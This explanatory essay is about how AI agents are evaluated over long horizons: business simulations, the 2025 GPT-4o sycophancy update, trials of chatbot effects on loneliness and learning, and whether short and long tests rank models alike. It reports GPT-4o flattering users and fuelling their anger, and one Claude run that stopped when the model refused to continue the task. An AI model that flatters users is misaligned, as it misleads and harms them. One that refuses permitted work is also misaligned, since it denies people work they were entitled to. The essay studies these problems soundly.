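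The models would have done better by patiently following a short list of rules, but this is weaker evidence that they lack steadiness than it seems, because the program had two advantages. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it and kept the best, using the same random seed on which they tested the models. The program also places its advertising using the simulator's own table of which channels work best for which customers, while the models have to discover this from their sales records. A fairer test would choose the version on some seeds, score it on others, and make it learn about the channels for itself. The program's score proves that simple decisions can reach $15.76 million, but until someone runs that test, it remains unclear whether an agent without the table could have found them.

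The comparison has also changed between versions of the paper, so the dollar figures are much less stable than their precision suggests. According to The Decoder's article on earlier results, *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup*, Claude Fable 5 reached $47.15 million, Claude Opus 4.8 $27.8 million and GPT-5.5 $21.3 million, all above the program's $15.76 million. In the July 2026 version, the program's score is the same, but all three models score below it. One of Claude Fable 5's earlier runs had stopped because the model refused to continue, and in its other two a different model answered some of the requests. The cause of the drop is unclear. There were few runs and their results varied widely, so luck could explain part of it, and changes to the simulator or the setup could explain the rest.

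### Clients, contracts and fish

In YC-Bench, growth creates later costs. The agent runs a small company for a year, starting with $200,000, and earns money by accepting contracts and assigning staff to them. Every completed contract gives the staff who worked on it a permanent pay rise. Suppose a contract leads to rises worth $200 a month. If the agent completes it in mid-January, eleven payrolls remain, so the rises cost $2,200 by the end of the year. If the agent completes it in mid-November, they cost $200. The staff also become more productive, so completing the contract early may still be better, but the agent can't tell from the contract's price alone.

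Trust between the company and its clients also builds up slowly. Each successful contract reduces the work that the client's later contracts require, by up to half, and slightly weakens trust with every other client. About a third of the clients are traps that offer attractive fees. Once the agent accepts one of their contracts, the work grows until the deadline is nearly impossible to meet, and missing it costs 35 per cent of the advertised fee. Nothing identifies these clients in advance, so the agent has to notice a pattern of failures. It also has to write down their names, because it sees only the last 20 turns of its history and its own notes.

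He et al. ran 12 models on three random seeds each. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million, GLM-5 with $1.21 million, and GPT-5.4 also passed $1 million. Seven of the 12 models lost money on average. The strongest models chose one or two clients early and stayed with them, and their lead became visible after about 60 days. Half the models accepted contracts from the trap clients more often than they would have by chance, and these contracts accounted for 47 per cent of bankruptcies. In about two-thirds of the runs, the agent never wrote a note about avoiding a client.

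FM-Bench (2026) extends the period to 20 simulated years and tests 15 models. Its agents make investments that are slow to pay off, and they have to renew contracts before they expire. The better models started renewals well before the deadline and kept their cash invested. They also cut back on slow investments as the end approached, which is sensible when nothing after year 20 counts. No model worked out the market's hidden prices, even after hundreds of rejected bids. The ranking of the models settled only late in the run.

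In all these simulations, the damage eventually costs the agent money. The damage can also be to a resource that the agent uses up. Imagine a lake with 100 tonnes of fish, where the stock left after each year's catch grows by a quarter, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. An agent can catch 20 tonnes a year indefinitely, because the remaining 80 grow back to 100. An agent that takes 40 tonnes a year catches 120 tonnes in the first three years, while one that takes 20 catches 60. In the fourth year, less than 5 tonnes are left, and the first agent catches them all. The agent that takes 20 tonnes a year overtakes it in total catch in year seven.

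BioBlue tests language models on problems where the delayed harm falls on a resource, or on a second objective that the agent neglects while pursuing the first. A business simulation scored only on cash is badly suited to detecting neglect of a second objective, because wearing out staff or polluting a river changes the score only if the designers made it affect cash.

### The designers choose the delays

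The most serious objection to long simulations is that their designers decide what happens in them. One designer might write a rule that customers leave after three weeks of shortages, while another who thinks customers forgive quickly might write a different rule and get a different winner. When Chen and colleagues removed the competitors from CEO-BENCH, it became significantly easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to make money. This shows that the designers' settings affect the simulation's difficulty, but because only one model was tested, it is unclear whether they also affect how models rank.

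The builders reply that their simulations are based partly on real businesses and research. In the first Vending-Bench, an emailed order got a reply only if the wholesaler existed, and the reply used real information about the firm's products. Vending-Bench 2 bases its late deliveries, difficult suppliers and refund demands on Andon Labs' experience running real vending machines. Chen and colleagues take their rules for customer behavior from economics and psychology, including the finding that people react more strongly to losses than to equal gains.

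These foundations better support the choice of events in the simulation than the events' size and timing. Suppliers do deliver late and unhappy customers do leave, but a theory of loss aversion doesn't specify how many days pass before they go. In the first Vending-Bench, even the figures for how strongly sales respond to price came from a language model, GPT-4o, which made up three numbers for each product. A ranking would be more convincing if it stayed the same after the evaluator doubled the delays, halved the customer losses and reran all the models. Some runs cost several hundred dollars (Claude Opus 4.8's best run of CEO-BENCH cost $348), so few evaluators are likely to test many settings this way.

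### Suppliers that talk back

Language models make simulated suppliers more realistic, because an agent can write to them in ordinary English and haggle. They also make runs hard to repeat. The same email may get a generous answer one day and a firm one the next, and when the company behind the supplier's model updates or withdraws it, the test changes for everyone who takes it later. Chen and colleagues add that such a supplier can be too easy to persuade, so that an agent gets a discount for a promise that no real wholesaler would believe. (Whether tests of this kind also encourage agents to deceive is a separate problem.)

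CEO-BENCH uses fixed rules for almost everything. A customer buys if the quality is high enough for the price, and persuasion has no effect. Some events are still random, but each component of the simulator has its own random number generator. If all the components shared one generator, an agent that bought one extra piece of market research would use up a random number and change every later chance event, from cancellations to competitors' launches. With separate generators, two agents run on the same seed can face many of the same chance events.

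Shared luck makes comparisons more precise. When two agents' scores have the same standard deviation s and a correlation of ρ, the difference between their averages over n paired runs has a standard error of

s × √(2(1 − ρ) / n).

In the earlier example, with a standard deviation of $3,000 and four runs, the error is about $2,100 if the two agents' luck is uncorrelated and $1,500 if the correlation is 0.5. Reaching $1,500 without that correlation would take twice as many runs. YC-Bench goes further and makes the world's response to each action fully deterministic, so differences between runs on the same seed can come only from the agent.

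Fixed rules make a simulation less realistic, because real suppliers can be charmed, bullied and misled. A business owner would want to know how well an agent deals with them.

### Learning the simulator instead of the business

One problem with fixed rules is that an agent can profit from learning them. The failed deliveries in the first Vending-Bench are a mild example. Goods arrived after the agent's morning had begun, and a model that happened to check again in the afternoon avoided a catastrophe, but this is weak evidence of skill at retail. The CEO-BENCH reference policy is a clearer example, because it gained from a table that exists only inside the simulator.

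Training makes this more likely. He et al. consider YC-Bench safe from models that have already seen the answers, because its world is new, but they have published the code. Developers can now train a model in that world, and it may learn that a particular kind of contract always pays there without learning anything about contracts elsewhere. An evaluator can check for this by changing the numbers in the simulator and keeping some versions private. A model that has learned to watch its customers should cope with these changes better than one that has memorised the right price.

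These checks cannot reveal a cost that the simulator leaves out. Chen and colleagues reduce NovaMind's product to a single quality score because they found no reliable way to judge more specific changes. They also omit legal compliance, security and fundraising to keep runs affordable. An agent that left its customers' data unprotected for all 500 days would therefore lose nothing by it, and extending the simulation to 5,000 days would not change that.

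## The case for measuring what happens to people afterwards

A simulation leaves out harms that its designers did not foresee, but real people still experience them. Some researchers therefore want evaluators to follow a system's users for weeks or months and measure how they are doing. They think neither simulated customers nor on-the-spot ratings can replace this follow-up. The best-known example of misleading ratings is an update that OpenAI made to ChatGPT in April 2025.

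### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains these models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A click records what a user thinks of an answer, usually before the user has acted on it. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

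Before releasing the GPT‑4o update, OpenAI ran its usual offline evaluations, which put fixed sets of questions to the model. It also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI looked at their ratings and usage. The results of both looked good. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to rely on the test results and go ahead. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight.

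The case is weaker evidence for long follow-up than that admission suggests. OpenAI published no measurement of how users of either version were doing weeks later, so nobody can say how much harm the update did. The company noticed the problem after two days of monitoring, and a sycophancy test before release might have caught it sooner. People who favour short tests with thorough checks can therefore also cite the case, especially since OpenAI responded by adding a sycophancy test. The cause is also uncertain, because OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. Even long-term satisfaction measures what people think of the product, which may differ from how well they are doing.

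### Ratings of the chatbot and satisfaction with friends

Controlled trials can provide the missing measurement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied similar behaviour over three weeks. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a group without a chatbot or to one of three chatbots, with which participants discussed personal matters every other day. One chatbot agreed with its users, one stayed neutral and one challenged them, but their instructions were otherwise the same.

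After each session, people with the agreeable chatbot felt better and more understood than the others, and found the conversation more helpful. But over the three weeks they were less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral chatbot, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference was a fifth of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.20). The two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people.

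Here the immediate ratings did not match the later outcome. A developer who relied on the ratings would have picked the agreeable chatbot. In a separate study, 54.6 per cent of the 500 people who tried all three chatbots also picked it. But the evidence for harm is modest. Ibrahim and her co-authors had preregistered social satisfaction only as an exploratory measure, and they found no significant effect on how well participants felt other people understood them.

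The two measurements also covered different things, the chatbot and people's social lives, so time may explain only part of the difference between them. In another of the team's studies, people who had a single conversation with the agreeable chatbot thought they would need more effort to make someone close to them understand (d = 0.18). An evaluator who asked about such expectations on the first day could have seen a warning.

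In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked the same question repeatedly, which isolates the effect of time. They had 2,028 British adults talk to one of five versions of the model Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made the model warmer or colder by adding or subtracting a *steering vector*, a fixed pattern of numbers, in its internal calculations. The versions ranged from formal and distant to openly seeking a relationship.

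After the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. Kirk and her colleagues concluded that short-term preferences like those developers use in training overestimate how much people will like such behaviour in the long run.

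The warm versions were rated higher both early and late in the trial, but their lead shrank. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the ratings would have met about 11 sessions after the trial ended. Engagement is also an incomplete measure. People with the warm versions felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended, although four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. This sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so a three-week trial would have missed much of the rise.

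### Advice, and how people felt weeks later

Early measurements can also make a system look worse than it is. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with 2,302 British adults. Each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score, which they measured before the conversation, straight after it and two to three weeks later.

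| When measured | Well-being of the advice group compared with the hobby group | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Two to three weeks later | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |

Someone who stopped measuring at the end of the conversation would have concluded that asking for advice was worse for people than chatting about hobbies. At the follow-up there was no clear difference. This makes sense if talking about a problem is briefly unpleasant. But the two intervals overlap, so the evidence that the gap shrank is weaker than the evidence that it existed at first.

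The conversations influenced people's behaviour. At the follow-up, 75.6 per cent of the advice group said they had acted on GPT-4o's suggestions, compared with 59.5 per cent of the hobby group. Even among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62 per cent had followed the advice. These results don't show whether talking to GPT-4o was better than talking to nobody, because both groups used it.

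Longer measurement sometimes favours AI. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a well-being app for students at several universities. Loneliness and sense of belonging changed slightly more favourably among the app's users than in the comparison group. The standardised effects were tiny, at −0.03 for loneliness and 0.04 for belonging.

### Practice with AI, exams without it

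The clearest reversal comes from mathematics lessons. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) tested two tutors based on GPT-4 with about 1,000 high-school pupils. The tutored sessions covered about 15 per cent of the curriculum in three grades. GPT Base was an unrestricted chatbot, while GPT Tutor had safeguards and guidance from teachers. Pupils practised with or without a tutor and then took an exam on their own.

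| Group | Practice score compared with pupils who had no AI | Exam score compared with pupils who had no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48 per cent higher | 17 per cent lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127 per cent higher | About the same |

Anyone judging by practice scores would have recommended both tutors. On the exam, which pupils took without AI, those who had practised with GPT Base did worse than those who had practised without AI. Those who had used GPT Tutor did not do measurably better, despite their much higher practice scores. The researchers think pupils used GPT Base as a crutch. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, they relied on it to solve the problems and did not learn the underlying concepts well enough.

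The comparison depends on the pupils who had no AI. Without them, the researchers would have known only that pupils did well in practice and badly in the exam, which can happen for many reasons. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a pilot analysis with this problem. Students scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than in supervised exams without it. But the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so the authors could not attribute the gap to AI.

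Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar experiment with 52 software developers who had to learn Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for the programming language Python. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, and half had access to an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

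The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Its average quiz score was 50 per cent, against 67 per cent for the group without AI (d = 0.74, p = 0.01). That is a gap of 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score, although the published accounts describe the AI group's score as 17 per cent lower. The largest difference was on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people need to check what an AI system writes.

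How the developers used the assistant seemed to matter. The four who left all the coding to it took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 per cent. The seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. The groups were small, and the developers chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have scored higher because they were more interested in learning.

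Neither experiment needed a long wait to detect the problem. What exposed it was taking the AI away, and in Shen and Tamkin's trial the quiz came only minutes after the coding. That helps the case for short tests, provided that someone thinks of testing people without help. It also means that the trial contains no late outcome to compare with the early one. As Anthropic, which employs Tamkin, acknowledges in its own account, it is unknown whether the quiz score predicts skill in the longer term. (Whether AI-written code itself causes trouble later is a separate question.)

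### A month of conversations

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most widely cited trial of extended chatbot use. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. At the end, they measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, adjusting for each person's starting level.

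With time spent chatting held equal, people who used either voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. The researchers say that these advantages "diminished at high usage levels", meaning that they were smaller for people who chatted for more minutes per day, not that they faded over the weeks. The published comparison does not show whether a one-week test would have ranked voice and text differently.

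People who chatted for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the study and saw less of other people. But the researchers did not assign people to long or short sessions, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have chatted more.

Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and her colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain the change. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) followed people for a week and included a control group. Participants felt less lonely after each daily chatbot session, but loneliness also fell in the control group, and the chatbot group was significantly less lonely on only four of the seven days. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had some participants talk to the chatbot Replika daily for three weeks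 while others played word games, which helps to separate the effect of the chatbot from that of having something to do every day.

### Two weeks without AI

Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots, so researchers can also study the effects of chatbots by having users go without them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to go without AI for two weeks and 319 to go without it for one day, and blocked more than thirty AI assistants to enforce this. Most participants used AI mainly to get things done, and only 3.2 per cent of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

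Loneliness fell more in the two-week group, by 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.03). That group also met more people in person, and its hours of work did not change noticeably. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. Thumbs-up ratings do not measure the loss of such conversations, because a user who gets a good answer from a chatbot rates it highly, and nothing records the conversation with a colleague that never took place.

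Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was still there, at 0.16 standard deviations. People in the two-week group now also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, by 0.18 standard deviations in each case. Neither of these differences had been significant when the break ended, and the researchers suggest that such effects may take longer to develop.

These results call for some caution because everyone knew which group they were in and nearly all the outcomes were self-reported. The break had no significant effect on mood or general well-being. The two-week group reported using AI less at the follow-up, so the lasting difference in loneliness may be due to continued lower use rather than a delayed effect of the break. The trial compared using AI with not using it, so a developer could not use the result to choose between two models.

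### Small effects and missing people

Most of these effects are small, so trials need many participants. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a trial that measures each person once needs roughly

n = 16 / d²

people in each of two groups. For an effect of 0.2, that is 400 per group, and for an effect of 0.1 it is 1,600. Measuring everyone at the start reduces the number. If people's scores before and after have a correlation of r, the researchers can multiply n by (1 − r²), so a correlation of 0.8 brings 1,600 down to about 580. Zhao and colleagues managed with just over 300 per group partly because they measured each person's loneliness several times.

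Some participants drop out before the study ends. This does little harm to the results if they leave at random, but people who dislike a chatbot or feel worse because of it may be more likely to quit. Suppose 80 out of 100 users feel 5 points better after a week, while the other 20 feel 10 points worse and quit. The average gain is 5 points among those who remain, but only 2 points among all 100. The analysis in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* included only people who completed all seven days, so its results could be biased in this way.

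In the UK trial of personal advice, about 95 per cent of participants returned, and the dropout rate did not differ noticeably between groups. The researchers paid at least £12 an hour for the first session and raised this to £18 for the second. Kirk and colleagues kept 89 per cent of their participants for four weeks. In Zhao's trial, 442 of the 625 participants answered the final survey. The response rate was 76 per cent in the two-week group but only 66 per cent in the one-day group.

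A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. If a share m of the participants is missing, the average effect over everyone is

(1 − m) × effect among those who answered + m × effect among those who did not.

About 29 per cent of the people in Zhao's trial were missing from the results (m ≈ 0.29). If dropout had been equal in the two groups, it would have taken an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations in the opposite direction among the missing people to cancel the reduction of 0.16. That would be large by the standards of these trials, so dropout alone probably doesn't explain the result, but it does make the size of the effect uncertain. If 5 per cent had been missing, the opposite effect would have had to be about 3 standard deviations, which is hardly believable.

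### Results that arrive after the model has changed

A four-week trial takes much longer than four weeks, because researchers also have to design it, recruit people and analyse the results. The UK trial ran in July 2025 with a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, which was a year and a half old when the paper appeared in November 2025. OpenAI says it made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, about one every ten weeks. It withdrew the sycophantic update within days, long before a trial could have followed anyone for a month.

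A trial can stay useful for longer if it tests a type of behaviour instead of a particular product. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to measure the effects of different amounts of warmth. They also had another model score 100 existing models for warmth, and estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as Llama with 0.28 of the full steering vector added. An evaluator could quickly place a new model on this scale and use the trial's results to estimate how people would react to it. This assumes that a given amount of warmth affects people in the same way when the model is much more capable, which only another trial could confirm.

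Delay also limits how developers can use the results. OpenAI could restore the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day, but a company that waits three months to learn how an update affects loneliness must either hold the update back or let people use it in the meantime. Developers would therefore like to predict late outcomes from early ones.

### Exposing people to harm

Researchers may have to give people a chatbot to find out whether it harms them. Precautions can reduce the risk, but they also limit what the researchers learn. In the UK trial, a second model checked each of GPT-4o's messages and had it replace any that looked harmful. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful message. The trial found no lasting harm from the advice, but the filter had already removed the messages most likely to cause it. Partly for ethical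 reasons, the researchers also limited the study to a single conversation with members of the general public, although the most serious public concerns are about people in distress who talk to a chatbot for weeks.

Taking AI away from people, as Zhao and colleagues did, avoids exposing them to a new risk. But this works only for systems people already use, so it cannot show whether a new model is safe to release.

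Trials of this size are also likely to miss rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,302 people would have a 79 per cent chance of including no such case. OpenAI said in April 2025 that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. At the same rate, 50,000 of them would be seriously harmed.

If a developer skips trials, users are still exposed to an untested model when it is released. The developer could learn more from a release by giving the new version to a randomly chosen share of consenting users, leaving the rest on the old one, and comparing the groups for several months. One group would have the worse version during that time. Organisers of medical trials face the same problem, and they often set rules in advance for stopping early if one treatment is clearly doing harm.

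## Do short and long tests rank systems differently?

Long simulations and follow-up studies are slow and expensive, and a developer who only wants to choose between systems may not need them. If short tests rank the systems in the same order as long ones, the developer can usually pick the right system from the short tests alone.

*Spearman's rank correlation* measures how well two rankings agree. For n systems without ties, take the difference d between each system's two ranks and calculate

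ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n(n² − 1)].

The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, near 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

### One shop for a month and for a year

*StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It put seven models in charge of the same simulated online clothes shop. Each model ran the shop in 11 scenarios of 30 to 45 days and, separately, for a full year. Scores range from 0 to 1. Growth in net assets counts for 70 per cent of the score, on-time shipping and handling of returns for 20 per cent, and attending to the shop throughout for 10 per cent.

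| Model | Score, 30–45 days | Score, full year | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.700 | 0.976 | 1st to 1st |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.668 | 0.971 | 2nd to 3rd |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.629 | 0.966 | 3rd to 4th |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.587 | 0.974 | 4th to 2nd |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.552 | 0.496 | 5th to 7th |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.538 | 0.783 | 6th to 6th |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.387 | 0.862 | 7th to 5th |

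The squared differences in rank add up to 14, so ρ is 0.75. A developer who chose by the short scenarios would have picked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which also came first over the year. The changes in order among the top four mean little. Their scores for the year are within 0.01 of each other, and agents get no extra credit for growing faster than the best scripted policy, so the scores can't separate agents that reach that level. The only large reversal was near the bottom, where Gemini 3.8 Flash beat Muse Spark 1.2 by 0.165 in the short scenarios and lost to it by 0.366 over the year.

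Test length may not have caused that reversal. The researchers ran the models in Claude Code with extended thinking for the year-long test, but used a different program, goose, for the short scenarios. The short scenarios also included scripted shocks, such as supplier failures and a crash in demand, while the year-long test had none. Gemini 3.8 Flash may work badly in Claude Code. Seven models are also too few to estimate the correlation precisely, and a rough 95 per cent interval runs from about 0 to 0.96.

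### Tasks grouped by how long they take a person

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, used 396 separate tasks instead of one continuous business. They sorted the tasks into four groups by how long a person would need: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and more than 2 hours. Each group has 33 tasks in each of three fields: software engineering, web research and document processing. Ten open models attempted every task three times in each of two software setups, producing 23,392 completed runs.

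The usual score, pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The researchers add several measures of reliability, including pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. Their reliability decay curve shows how pass^k falls as tasks get longer. If attempts are independent and every task is equally hard, pass^k equals p^k, where p is pass@1. Real tasks vary greatly in difficulty, so pass^k can be much higher. In an earlier benchmark that they cite, GPT-4o passed 61 per cent of single attempts and had a 25 per cent chance of passing all eight attempts at a task, whereas 0.61⁸ is about 2 per cent.

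Their *graceful degradation score* gives credit for partly finished work:

GDS = w(1)c(1) + w(2)c(2) + … + w(m)c(m).

Here c(i) is 1 if the agent completes subtask i correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and the weights w(i) add up to 1. In a task about a slow database query, finding the cause is worth 0.25 and making a working fix is worth 0.35, so an agent that does both but damages the data and fails the final tests scores 0.60.

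The *variance amplification factor* is the variance of success on the longer tasks divided by the variance on the shorter ones. The four strongest models have factors of about 2.4 to 2.6, and the weakest has 0.26. The factor mostly follows from the success rates, though Khanal and his co-authors call a high one a signature of capability. A pass-or-fail result with success rate p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. MiniMax M2.5 passes 93.9 per cent of the shorter tasks and 83.2 per cent of the longer ones. Those rates alone imply a factor of 2.4, close to the measured 2.6.

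The last measure, the *meltdown onset point*, is meant to find the step at which an agent stops behaving coherently. It uses the entropy of the agent's last five tool calls,

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i),

where p(i) is the share of those calls that used tool i. A meltdown begins when H rises above 1.711 bits. With five calls, that requires at least four different tools. An agent stuck repeating one command has an entropy of zero, so the measure misses it, and the researchers have yet to check the measure against runs that people have labelled. Their finding that strong models melt down most often (DeepSeek V3 did so in 19 per cent of its runs on the longest tasks) may only mean that strong models use a wider mix of tools.

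The changes in rank appear in pass@1. These are the results for the eight strongest models, in per cent, with 95 per cent intervals.

| Model | Tasks of up to 5 minutes | Tasks of more than 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9 ± 4.0 | 66.7 ± 9.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9 ± 4.5 | 79.8 ± 7.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9 ± 4.5 | 82.8 ± 7.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9 ± 5.1 | 79.8 ± 7.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8 ± 7.6 | 51.5 ± 9.1 |
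| Qwen3 30B | 75.8 ± 8.6 | 34.3 ± 9.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7 ± 8.6 | 54.5 ± 9.1 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7 ± 8.1 | 55.6 ± 10.1 |

GLM-4.5 Air ranks first on the short tasks but fourth on the longest, while Mistral 24B rises from eighth to fifth. The correlation between the two rankings is about 0.80 across all ten models. The researchers say that the rankings diverge substantially, but no pair has one model clearly ahead on the short tasks and the other clearly ahead on the longest. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B, for example, are practically tied on the short tasks and 20 points apart on the longest. Missing a difference is a milder fault than getting the order wrong, but it can still lead to a poor choice. Anyone choosing among the top four by their short scores is close to guessing, and choosing GLM-4.5 Air means a success rate 13 to 16 points lower on the longest tasks than choosing any of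 the other three.

Even GLM-4.5 Air's fall in rank is uncertain, because a second table in the paper gives somewhat different success rates for the same models and setup. In that table, GLM-4.5 Air is fourth on both the shortest and the longest tasks, MiniMax M2.5 is first on both, and the correlation is about 0.92. According to the text, Llama 3.3 70B also climbs to third or fourth place on the longest tasks, but it is sixth in one table and seventh in the other.

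The type of task affected the systems' ranking more than its length did. On tasks longer than half an hour, Llama 3.3 70B passed 68 per cent of web research tasks and 12 per cent of software engineering tasks, while Mistral 24B passed 46 and 70 per cent. How long a task takes a person is also a poor guide to how much an agent has to do. Some document tasks that take 45 minutes or more need only four to eight tool calls.

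### Making the same task longer

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, avoid this problem by extending tasks one level at a time. Their benchmark, HORIZON, measures length by H*, the smallest number of actions with which a perfect agent could finish. *Depth extension* inserts steps that no agent can skip, such as making a file read-only and checking this before making it writable. At level s, the length is

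H*(s) = H*(base) + Δ(s),

where Δ(s) is the number of added actions. *Breadth extension* joins s independent tasks into one job, with a few extra actions, ε(s), for switching between them:

H*(s) = H*(1) + … + H*(s) + ε(s).

According to its project page, *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* used depth extension for operating-system and database tasks, up to level 8. It used breadth extension for websites, up to level 4, and for a simulated pair of robot arms, up to level 5.

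Success held up or declined slowly over the first levels and then dropped sharply, at very low levels for websites and at higher levels for operating systems and databases. After the drop, the models' scores in these three fields were close together because all were low, so a test can be too long to tell systems apart. It can also be too short. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested nine models on tasks of 2 to 16 steps, and eight of them had perfect or near-perfect scores at two steps. One of these, Qwen2.5-72B, was still perfect at four steps but succeeded only about one time in eight at sixteen.

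To find out why agents failed, Wang and his co-authors had a language model sort more than 3,100 records into seven categories: trouble in the environment, misread instructions, planning errors, false assumptions, early mistakes that build up, instructions that are still visible but ignored, and information lost from memory. Planning errors were the most common. Two experts who labelled the same 40 failures agreed at κ = 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model and one expert reached 0.84, so the model may have learned that expert's use of the categories.

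HORIZON provides little evidence about rankings because the researchers tested only GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, in all four fields. They also built the website and operating-system tasks from ones that GPT-5-mini had solved in a trial run, which gave that model an advantage at the first level.

### Scores on other benchmarks

Rankings from any two benchmarks differ somewhat, whatever their length. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, so the 0.75 in StoreBench is about typical for two different tests. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that comparing models released years apart raises the correlation. StoreBench compares only recent models, so its agreement may be stronger than usual.

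Few researchers have compared ordinary benchmark scores with results in long simulations for the same models, and the closest comparisons give weaker correlations. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), 30 models predicted events in simulated worlds. Their accuracy correlated at 0.48 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and at 0.43 with their accuracy on real events. The models only made forecasts and did not have to run anything. In *LiveTradeBench* (2025), models traded in live markets. The correlation between their returns and their LMArena scores, which come from people voting on chatbots' answers, was 0.054 for US shares and −0.38 for the prediction market Polymarket. But success in one market also hardly predicted success in the other, so much of the trading result may have been luck.

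*EarlyEval* (2026) compares early and late results within the same runs. Its method stops an agent partway through a task and predicts whether it would have passed. Depending on the benchmark, 59 to 81 per cent of agents kept the same rank as in the full runs. This measure is strict, since two neighbouring agents swapping places counts as two mismatches. But the tasks end in a pass or a fail, so none of them involves a profit that starts high and later disappears.

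### Reversals that are only noise

In HORIZON's robot tasks, two models appear to swap ranks, with Claude Sonnet 4 ahead at the shortest length and GPT-5-mini ahead at the next. The published averages are consistent with 27 attempts per model at each length, and the 95 per cent intervals below treat those attempts as independent.

| Length | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 93% (77 to 98) | 96% (82 to 99) |
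| Next | 41% (24 to 59) | 26% (13 to 45) |

The intervals overlap at both lengths, and Claude's lead at the shortest length is due to one successful attempt. The data are consistent with either a real reversal or the two models being equally good.

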